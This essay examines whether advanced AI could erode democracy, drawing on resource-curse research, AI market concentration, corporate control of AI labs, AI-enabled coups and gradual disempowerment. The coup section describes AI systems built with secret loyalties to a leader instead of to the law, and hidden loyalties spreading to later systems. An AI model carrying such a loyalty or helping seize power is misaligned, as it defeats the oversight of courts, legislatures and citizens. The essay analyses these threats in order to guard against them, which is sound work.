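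Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers and Indonesia became democratic. Even the Arabian evidence may mislead. As *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) explains, oil may have helped some tiny monarchies survive as independent states, while similar places without oil became part of larger neighbours. That leaves researchers with plenty of small, oil-rich monarchies but hardly any small, poor ones to compare them with.

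Studies using other methods also disagree. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the link varied considerably between regions. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses petroleum geology, which governments cannot choose, to separate the effect of oil from the effect of decisions about drilling. On that evidence, oil holds back democracy but makes countries richer.

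Perhaps the most relevant evidence for AI comes from countries where oil production began to fall. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 producers before and after the year their production peaked. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with those of the other producers. Fifteen years after it, their scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to that trend. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. The reverse may well hold too, with governments becoming less responsive when they gain revenue that they don't have to raise from their people. Something else could have caused the changes, but it would have had to coincide with the peaks in many countries and at different dates.

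Oil has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule, though researchers still disagree about whether there is a general political resource curse. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into autocracies, and most predictions about AI and lost political power are about democracies.

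### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a working legal system, long before it found oil. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can handle a windfall, but it provides little evidence about whether a democracy could survive if most people's work became worthless.

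The Gulf states are harder to reconcile with either side's argument. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, ask why some oil-rich rulers are generous to their people and others are not. In a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, they compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar amounts per head from resources and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed extremely poor. Accounts of the curse sometimes miss this difference. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given its record on child deaths.

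Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of rebels, who threatened them in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers used welfare to win people over, so people whose work the state hardly needed still benefited, because they could be dangerous. But they remained dependent on the sultan and did not gain the power to remove him.

Brock Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found the same combination in a larger group of countries that discovered major resources after 1950. The discoveries raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but they weakened democratic institutions. These findings count against Drago and Laine's claim that rulers with resource income stop investing in people, but support the narrower claim that people can lose political influence while their lives improve.

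Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from rulers made rich by AI. A ruler who gave in to rebels could take back his concessions once he felt safe, and surveillance and armed drones, which Amodei also fears, might make him feel safe permanently. This is a serious objection, but it depends on what AI can do for an army or a secret police force, since unemployment alone would not stop people from revolting.

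### Why did rulers extend the vote?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a well-known explanation of why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote. When the poor threaten revolution, the elite can promise them money, but the promise isn't credible because the elite can stop paying once the threat passes. If a serious threat arises only one year in ten, a promise of $1,000 a year is worth about $100 a year on average, because the elite will pay only in the years when it is threatened. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because they can then set taxes themselves, even in years without a threat.

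Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account fairly well. After the House of Lords rejected an earlier bill in 1831, rioters burned part of Bristol, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, argued that reform would prevent revolution. But threats didn't always work, and Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions for votes for all men in the 1830s and 1840s despite their millions of signatures. Some governments also extended the vote without facing a revolution, as New Zealand did for women in 1893.

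The theory also explains how Oman's people could get welfare without votes. If the poor can threaten revolt nearly every year, the elite has to keep paying them, so the poor have less need of a vote to hold the elite to its promise.

Other scholars emphasise war, because a state that needs millions of soldiers has to persuade them and their families that the burden is fair. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than countries that did not. They argue that when governments conscripted poor men to fight, voters thought it fair to tax the rich more heavily. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and took it away for five years from most conscientious objectors. The same law gave women the vote only if they were over thirty, although many of the women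 who had made shells in munitions factories were younger.

Drago and Laine trace the link between weapons and power back to the Bronze Age, drawing on *Anarchy as Architect* by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite who fought from chariots could have the best weapons. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power then spread more widely. This pattern is plausible but has exceptions. The Assyrian kings conquered an empire with iron weapons but did not share power with their infantry. Prussia conscripted its men for most of the nineteenth century, but until 1918 rich men's votes counted for far more in elections to its own parliament.

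Taxation doesn't always lead to representation either. Historians have argued that parliaments in early modern England and France gained influence because kings needed their consent to raise taxes. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little sign of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

Ordinary people's labour matters less in other explanations of why the vote was extended. Politicians may extend the vote because they expect the new voters to support them. This helps explain why Britain's Conservatives opposed a Liberal reform bill in 1866 but passed a more radical one in 1867. Some members of an elite may want a wider electorate because it will support public services, such as clean water, over favours for a few families. Modernisation theorists think that rising incomes, education and skilled work make people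 more likely to demand democracy and better able to run it. Campaigners also changed many people's minds about who deserved a vote.

Workers can also be needed and still have no political power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no political rights. Today foreign workers make up most of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they can't vote there. Being needed gives workers political power only when they can refuse to work, and that usually requires some rights, such as the right to leave an employer or join a union. The first step of the argument is therefore true in some times and places but not in general.

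### If strikes, taxes and mass armies lost their force

These explanations imply different outcomes if rulers no longer need most people's work, including for people who already have the vote and people who still want it.

| Why rulers extended the vote | People still without it | People who already have it |
|---|---|---|
| They feared revolt | Would struggle to win it if machines could put down a revolt | Would keep it until rulers thought they could safely take it away |
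| They needed mass armies | Could no longer earn it by fighting | Would probably keep it, but lose an argument for taxing the rich |
| Politicians wanted new supporters | Could still gain it when a party expected to benefit | Would keep their influence as long as elections stayed fair |
| Incomes and education rose | Could gain it if they stayed prosperous and educated without jobs | Would be at risk mainly if they became poor or uneducated |

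We can partly check the claim about armies, because most rich democracies have given up mass conscription. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. Strikes have become much rarer in most rich countries since the 1970s. Workers may have lost influence over wages and taxes as a result, but they still help to choose governments.

Taxes give citizens mostly indirect influence, since people rarely refuse to pay as a group and employers often deduct the money before workers see it. A government that ruins its people has less income to tax, so it has a reason not to ruin them, even if nobody organises a protest. AI would remove this source of influence more directly than any other, because an AI company's profits could keep growing while most households became poorer.

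People in rich democracies have therefore lost much of the influence that came from military service, and some that came from strikes, but they still elect their governments. Those governments have still needed people's work and taxes, though. No democracy has yet had to manage without its people's military service, work and taxes all at once.

### Would established democracies be different?

The best reply to Drago and Laine is that most states that suffered from oil found it, or gained control of it, before they had strong democratic institutions. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, used combinations of similar countries to estimate how democratic 12 countries would have been if they had not discovered oil. Most became less democratic than estimated, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Andersen and Ross also cite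 several studies which found that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies.

Brazil provides a cleaner test, because a fixed formula determines which towns receive royalties from offshore oil. Local politicians can't change the formula, and the wells are too far away to affect the towns except through the money. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities and found that the royalties helped sitting politicians win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. In those towns, politicians hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigns. This supports the idea that courts, auditors and legislatures can protect voters from the political effects of a windfall. But an advantage for sitting politicians is much less serious than the loss of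 democracy, and people in these towns still had jobs.

Strong democracies aren't completely immune, either. Smith and Waldner describe a study by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe of American states since the late 1920s. It found that where oil and coal brought in more money, taxes were lower and elections for governor were less competitive, even though private companies owned the wells and mines. Drago and Laine add that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. A country that is a strong democracy today might be a weaker one by the time AI provides most of its revenue.

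Pensioners are another good reason to doubt that political power depends on work, because governments that want to win elections are usually careful about cutting pensions. Drago and Laine's supporters could reply that pensioners depend on sympathetic workers, who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. If almost nobody worked, that support would disappear. But people living on state payments would then make up nearly the whole electorate, and the owners of AI would be a tiny minority. As long as votes counted, it would be hard to win an election by promising to stop the payments.

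*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews research in which workers exposed to automation have turned towards right-wing populist parties, even in countries that compensate people who fall behind. This is evidence that workers displaced by machines can still use their votes to put pressure on governments. It doesn't show that they get what they need, since many of the parties they choose don't favour more generous payments.

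Laws and customs can also outlast the reasons people adopted them. Britain still has a monarch more than three centuries after Parliament won the struggle for power. Judges, officials and ordinary people often follow rules because they believe in them, and a ruler who wanted to end elections would have to persuade or defeat many of them. Most democracies also have constitutions that are hard to change, which gives the public time to resist.

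But the British monarchy is also a reason to worry, because it shows that a right can survive for centuries after it stops giving its holder control. Every law still needs the king's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. Voters could end up in the same position if parties still competed for their support but depended on a few AI companies for revenue and were therefore unwilling to upset them. Competition between countries could add to the pressure. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

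### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil-rich countries show that a government can become less accountable when it gets money without needing its people's work, but this is far from inevitable. AI differs from oil in ways that could make the danger smaller or greater.

Oil money goes straight to the government in most rentier states, whereas private companies will probably collect most of the profits from AI. Andersen and Ross argue that oil did little harm to democracy until governments took control from the foreign companies that had been keeping the profits. If AI works the same way, a government that owns the dominant AI company, or lives on taxes from a few AI companies, would be in the most danger of becoming a rentier state. Leaving the money in private hands would avoid that problem but risk letting rich owners control policy, which is what worries Amodei.

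AI could also spread more widely than oil because people can copy software, and Chinese, European and American companies already let anyone download some of their models. Wide access would give people more ways to earn a living and organise. It would help less if the valuable part of AI turned out to be the data centres and power stations, which cost billions and can't be copied.

Oil also runs out, and the 36 countries that Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic when their production fell. The prospect of falling income gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and a workforce for them. Income from AI might keep growing, so a country that lost its democracy because of AI could not count on falling income to restore it.

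The most worrying difference between oil states and an economy run by AI is that oil states still need people to run them. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and a large army. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike and cut off most of his exports, and the following February his generals declared the army neutral. Strikes and neutral soldiers would be much less of a threat to a ruler whose machines could pump the oil and patrol the streets.

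## Could AI put control in the hands of a few?

If machines could replace the oil workers and soldiers who failed the Shah, it would matter a great deal how many people controlled them. A small group could gain control by selling most of the world's AI services, by owning most of the computers that run them, or by keeping the strongest models to itself. A government's leaders could also use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who now limit their power by refusing orders.

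### Who owns the computers and sells the models?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

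Competition regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. If the other four American companies split their part of the 71% equally, the total for AI computing would be about 1,200. Unequal shares would raise it, but probably not past 1,800, the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. No company is close to owning all the computing, though ownership is becoming more concentrated.

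Some of the best-known AI developers own hardly any chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing, and that the five developers with the most computing were together probably using less than half. A cloud company could put a developer out of business by refusing to rent to it. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* puts Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, and companies expecting that much money have good reason to keep Anthropic in business.

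Competition is stronger in sales of the models themselves. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 and OpenAI revenue of over $25 billion a year by March. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). These figures show that OpenAI's early lead did not keep a rival out. They come from different months, so they don't give market shares, and revenue leaves out models that people download for free. Stanford HAI (2026) counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China.

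### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists and lawyers expect the number of companies selling AI to shrink. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Two railways between the same towns, for example, need twice the track to carry the same passengers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies already. One reason to expect fewer sellers is that training a model is expensive, while answering one more question costs very little. Another is that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which could improve the model and attract still more users.

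Goldstein and Salib reject both reasons. They argue that high training costs keep rivals out only if they are high relative to sales. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, but OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Imitators can also catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and less than two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting prior research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months.

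The leaders' spending is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Suppose a leader's training run costs $1 billion now and that cost triples each year, while the cost of matching an existing model keeps halving every eight months.

| Years from now | Leader's newest model | Matching the leader's model from a year earlier | Matching today's $1 billion model |
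|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | $350 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $9 billion | $1.1 billion | $125 million |
| 3 | $27 billion | $3.2 billion | $44 million |

On these assumptions, almost any company could soon afford to offer what AI can do today, as Goldstein and Salib say. But staying one year behind the leader would cost nine times as much in the third year as in the first, so the leader might have few close followers. That lack of competition would hardly matter for preparing tax returns, because a client gains little from software that is better than the job requires, but it could matter a great deal in war or hacking, where the side with the better system may win.

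Goldstein and Salib have a stronger case on user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers don't need many customers to build these environments. User data might matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's, but Goldstein and Salib consider the evidence for this weak.

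A bigger problem for their argument is that AI could speed up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that automating AI development could give one developer a huge advantage if it set off runaway progress. A rival that stayed six months behind would then fall further behind in ability, because the leader would make more progress in each six months than in the last.

There is little sign of monopoly so far. OpenAI charged seven-eighths less to process the same amount of text with GPT-5 than with o3, a less capable model. Barnett (2026) sees little basis yet for antitrust action, and Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that predictions of monopoly go beyond the evidence. Goldstein and Salib concede that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than the market for models.

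Competition could keep AI cheap without spreading power widely. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy worth $672 trillion in 2045, with four AI companies that have automated about 6% of it. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, but competition holds its profit to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion. That would be a smaller share of world output than Google's profit is today, so the companies' owners might not be especially rich. Goldstein and Salib still expect the companies to be immensely powerful. Banks and ministries that relied on them could not easily stop using all four, and might struggle to replace even one at short notice.

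### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, make it harder for a few companies to keep an ability to themselves. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The gap varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, while the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but four to six on public ones. Public tests may overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train for those tests.

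These gaps are short by the standards of ordinary business. Cloutier and colleagues think two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its money from. But a model can improve a lot in seven months. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Someone who wanted to use a stronger model to seize power would need the advantage only until the attempt was over.

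Open models do much less to spread power if a few companies and governments own most of the chips. If a government can run ten million copies of a model and its opponents can run only a thousand copies of the same model, the government has ten thousand times as many AI workers.

Companies already reserve some abilities for chosen customers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to selected partners and developed Fable 5 to bring Mythos's capabilities to the public, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Companies have a good reason to restrict access, because criminals can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But restricting access also lets the company decide who gets the most powerful tools.

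### Who controls the companies?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders kept control through one special share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and belongs to Founder LLC, a company in which each founder has one vote. Any four founders can therefore direct a majority of Anthropic's votes.

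The founders own much less of the company than this suggests. Dario Amodei's stake in the ordinary shares fell from 3.6% to 3.2% in the sale, according to a second Financial Express article, and the other founders have similar stakes. Together, the founders own about 22% of the ordinary shares. The votes from these shares and the special share give them about 61% of all votes.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but the directors they elect presumably could. So about a dozen people have the final say over one of the world's leading AI companies.

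Anthropic wants this arrangement so that it can put safety or the public good ahead of profit. It might well help the company turn down lucrative but dangerous work, even if ordinary shareholders might object. It also makes the founders harder to restrain if they make bad decisions. Other companies give one person even more control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and whose share sale concentrated power with Musk. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta.

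### Can a concentrated economy keep its democracy?

The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues that technology tends to produce monopolies unless governments prevent it. In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), he explains that an innovator starts with an advantage, then protects it by getting patents and buying possible rivals. The profits make a few people very rich, who can use their money to influence the politicians who might otherwise limit their market power. Goldstein and Salib's argument doesn't fully answer this, because an industry that could support many firms may still end up with one if the government lets the leader buy the others.

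The Nobel laureate Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks the harm AI does will depend on the society it enters. He thinks the United States of the 1950s and 1960s would probably have contained the damage, because it had steeply progressive taxes, strong antitrust policy and relatively equal incomes. Wealth is now, by his account, far more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He allows that AI might also provoke a backlash against the very rich.

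Krugman is probably right that people who already have political influence will find it easier to keep the gains from AI. But more equal wealth didn't guarantee political equality in the period he admires, when Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. The MIT economist Simon Johnson shares Krugman's worry about democracy in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (2025), an interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine, F&D.

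In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Roger Myerson (2026), another Nobel laureate, pays more attention to how organisations work. He distinguishes "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to look after something in person. The number of networkers grew enormously in the twentieth century because motors replaced physical labour, and the telegraph and its successors gave educated people more information to process. Myerson thinks this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

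AI can replace networkers, because their work is receiving information over the internet and sending back something useful. Myerson expects companies and government departments to become larger while fewer people direct them. Executives who now rely on regional managers have to listen to them, because the managers know things the executives don't and can quietly ignore a foolish instruction. If software could do the managers' jobs, executives would no longer have to pay them or be restrained by them.

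Myerson wants to protect democracy by strengthening local government. His earlier work on federalism explains that a mayor or governor who runs a place well can become a credible candidate for national office, so a national leader who performs badly has rivals whom voters already trust. Local governments with substantial budgets and responsibilities would also employ people whom the head of a national government could not simply replace.

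Large organisations won't necessarily grow, though. Goldstein and Salib think AI may favour small firms, which could use it for accounting, legal and design work they can't afford now. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the extreme case, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk (an unlikely but very harmful outcome).

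Voters could also redistribute the gains. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that there is a good chance the returns from automation will go to a few companies, but they argue that people will still be able to vote, tax the owners and regulate AI. This is a good answer to someone who worries only about money, but a weaker one to Kurz, who thinks that concentrated wealth makes governments less willing to tax and regulate.

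### Who had the stronger hand in June 2026?

The columnist Joel Kotkin argues in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) that the leading technology companies are more powerful than any state except China. He points out that Apple and Microsoft are each worth more than Italy or Canada. Such comparisons usually set a company's share value, which reflects all the future profits investors expect, against a country's output for one year. They are also weak evidence of who can give orders to whom.

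On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received no specific details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered this workaround minor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented.

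Two weeks later the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

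The government had more power than Anthropic. With one letter, and no vote or court hearing, it took away a product that Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic made promises about later models before it got its permission back. The company had some leverage, because American organisations wanted Mythos and only Anthropic could supply it, but not enough to refuse. Customers abroad lost both models because of a decision in Washington in which their own governments had no say.

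Companies can sometimes restrain governments too. Earlier in the year Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The company could hold out because a judge was willing to rule against the government and the government could not ignore the ruling.

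Where courts are weaker, even great wealth offers little protection from the state. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. It broke up his oil company and kept him in prison for ten years. His money could buy newspapers and politicians' goodwill, but the police and prison guards took their orders from the state. Rulers need people to obey them, and so far even the richest people have had to rely on staff who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. AI workers might do none of these things, which would make it easier to turn wealth into power.

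### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and some officers did not carry out orders to remove lawmakers. The lawmakers voted down the decree within hours. Machines built to obey the president might have removed them before they could vote.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The group might come from a government, an army or an AI company.

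They identify three risk factors. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems during development, and it could spread as those systems helped build later ones. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Because of this last factor, how far open models lag behind the best ones and who owns the chips matter for politics as well as for prices.

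Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI must not help anyone take power illegally, and to let independent experts test systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest AI, so that a legislature or court could check how the executive was using it. An army that bought its systems from more than one developer would be less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one system.

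Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and AI may not soon be able to replace enough people to make one possible. Holding a capital city against a hostile population takes physical force, and until robots and drones can provide most of it, soldiers will still be able to refuse orders. Surveillance and office work don't require robots, so officials could lose their power to obstruct a ruler long before soldiers do.

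The safeguards would also be hard to design. A system that refuses illegal orders needs a way to decide which orders are illegal, and Yoon insisted that his decree was lawful. Letting the developer decide gives a private company a veto over an elected government, and that is a reasonable objection even to Anthropic's refusal to assist with surveillance. If the government decides, the safeguard may fail when people need it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon "a warning shot". An independent court would be the best body to decide, but it would have to act within hours and understand the system well enough to know whether its ruling had taken effect.

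In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar has since argued that growing inequality and people's declining ability to understand the world could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. Testing AI systems for hidden loyalties would not prevent either trend.

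## Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

People could lose control even if nobody plans a coup or builds a secret loyalty into an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which governments, companies and individuals hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until institutions no longer respond to the people who depend on them. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen, and the researchers argue that making every system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

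### Why institutions mostly serve people

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, sue or take their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also serve people because they can't run without them, and call this implicit alignment. For example, a hospital has to keep its nurses healthy and willing to come to work, and nurses who see patients suffering may complain, bend the rules or resign. Drago and Laine describe another example when they claim that rulers look after people whose taxes they need.

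Being needed has never reliably protected people, as the plantations of the American South show. But if AI removed that need, people would have only explicit means of control, such as voting, which are crude. A voter gets one choice every few years to cover thousands of decisions. Until now, staff who knew the people they served have filled many of the gaps this leaves.

### From advice to dependence in one city

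Imagine a city that receives 10,000 benefit claims a month and has a hundred caseworkers, who spend about an hour and a half on each claim. The city buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends a decision. This is an improvement, because claimants get their money sooner and the caseworkers still decide.

A year later the caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, and when they overrule the system they are usually wrong. The city lays off ninety of them. The other ten have less than ten minutes for each claim, so they mostly just sign off on the system's recommendations. Software now decides who gets benefits, although the council never voted for that.

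The council could go back to the old system, but a neighbouring city that kept its caseworkers pays more for each claim and takes weeks longer, and its residents are asking why. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this stage, when institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and people lose the skills they no longer practise. In the council's own city, the last experienced caseworkers retire, and their replacements have never judged a claim from scratch.

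The rules also get longer. When caseworkers applied them, the rules had to be short enough to learn. Software can apply any number of rules, so the council adds an exception whenever somebody complains, and after ten years the rulebook is thousands of pages long.

Then voters elect a council that promised to be more generous to people who care for a sick relative. The council has every legal power it needs, but its members don't know which rules to change. They ask the AI system, and they can't check its answer. If they switch the system off, nobody gets paid next month.

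By now the city's voters have lost much of their control, though perhaps not permanently. *Policy myopia* argues that the loss is irreversible because people who have lost their skills can't challenge decisions. That doesn't follow, because the city could run the AI system for another two years while it trained new caseworkers and rewrote the rules. This would be expensive and unpopular, but possible. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people can keep control without supervising every action. By their standard, the council would still control a fully automated benefits office if it could read the rules, challenge the decisions and change both.

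### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen on a much larger scale. People influence the economy as workers, customers and owners. If AI took over their work, most people would lose their wages and then much of their influence as customers. AI would also make more of the decisions about what to build and whom to lend to.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He accepts that a few of them could end up with most of the economic power, but not that humanity as a whole would lose it. This is a good objection as long as courts enforce the owners' rights and the owners can tell whether AI is managing their money well.

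The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. The Shakers, an American religious sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century but forbade them to have children, and only a few are left. AI systems can write and pass on ideas that have no human followers, so an ideology that harmed people could keep spreading.

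Davidson thinks this is a great point, but he expects people to limit the damage because they would still choose what to read and watch. People who spent their time on harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who did well. Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that almost all purely economic solutions ignore where people's preferences come from. If AI wrote most of what people read from childhood, it would also shape what they wanted to read.

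Kulveit and colleagues share Drago and Laine's worry about governments that don't need their citizens' work. They add that AI could give governments far more influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies, but only a government that still answers to voters is likely to do it. Voters in turn need to know what the government is doing, and they might be getting their news from AI systems owned by those same companies.

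These connections can also help people. Voters who are still well off and well informed can defend the courts and the press, which then protect the voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect the connections to harm people instead, mainly because of competition, so their prediction depends heavily on how strong that competition is.

### How strong is the pressure to keep up?

Suppose two companies start with equal sales. The first keeps people in charge of its main decisions and grows by 8% a year. The second leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After twenty years, the first company still has 41% of their combined sales. If the growth rates are instead 10% and 30%, its share falls to 3%.

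In the first case, loyal customers or a small tax break might be enough to keep the cautious company going. In the second, it would probably need a law that made both companies, and their foreign rivals, keep people in charge. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. At present, people who check AI's work often catch expensive mistakes, so employing these checkers may even be profitable. That would change if AI became so reliable that checking mostly caused delays.

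Some institutions also face more competition than others. A city government can usually survive having a slow benefits office, but an army that takes an hour to decide could lose to one that takes a second.

### Work, understanding and accountability

The example of the city's rulebook makes it more plausible that, as Harari fears, people will no longer be able to follow finance and law. The rules grew because caseworkers no longer had to keep them all in mind, not because anyone wanted to confuse the public. The same could happen to tax codes, insurance contracts and trades between banks.

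Regulators and other experts might still follow these systems on the public's behalf. That would be much harder if only AI systems could investigate other AI systems, and if the results were difficult to measure. For example, it is harder to tell whether a bank lends fairly than to count plane crashes.

In *The Division of Understanding* (2026), the Princeton economist Giampaolo Bonomi studies a related problem, that people learn much of what they know about public affairs at work. Bonomi gives the example of a port. A customs specialist knows about inspections, and a terminal operator knows how to unload ships. Coordinators know how inspections, berths and railways fit together. When the government proposes expanding the port, the coordinators can judge the plan better because it affects all three.

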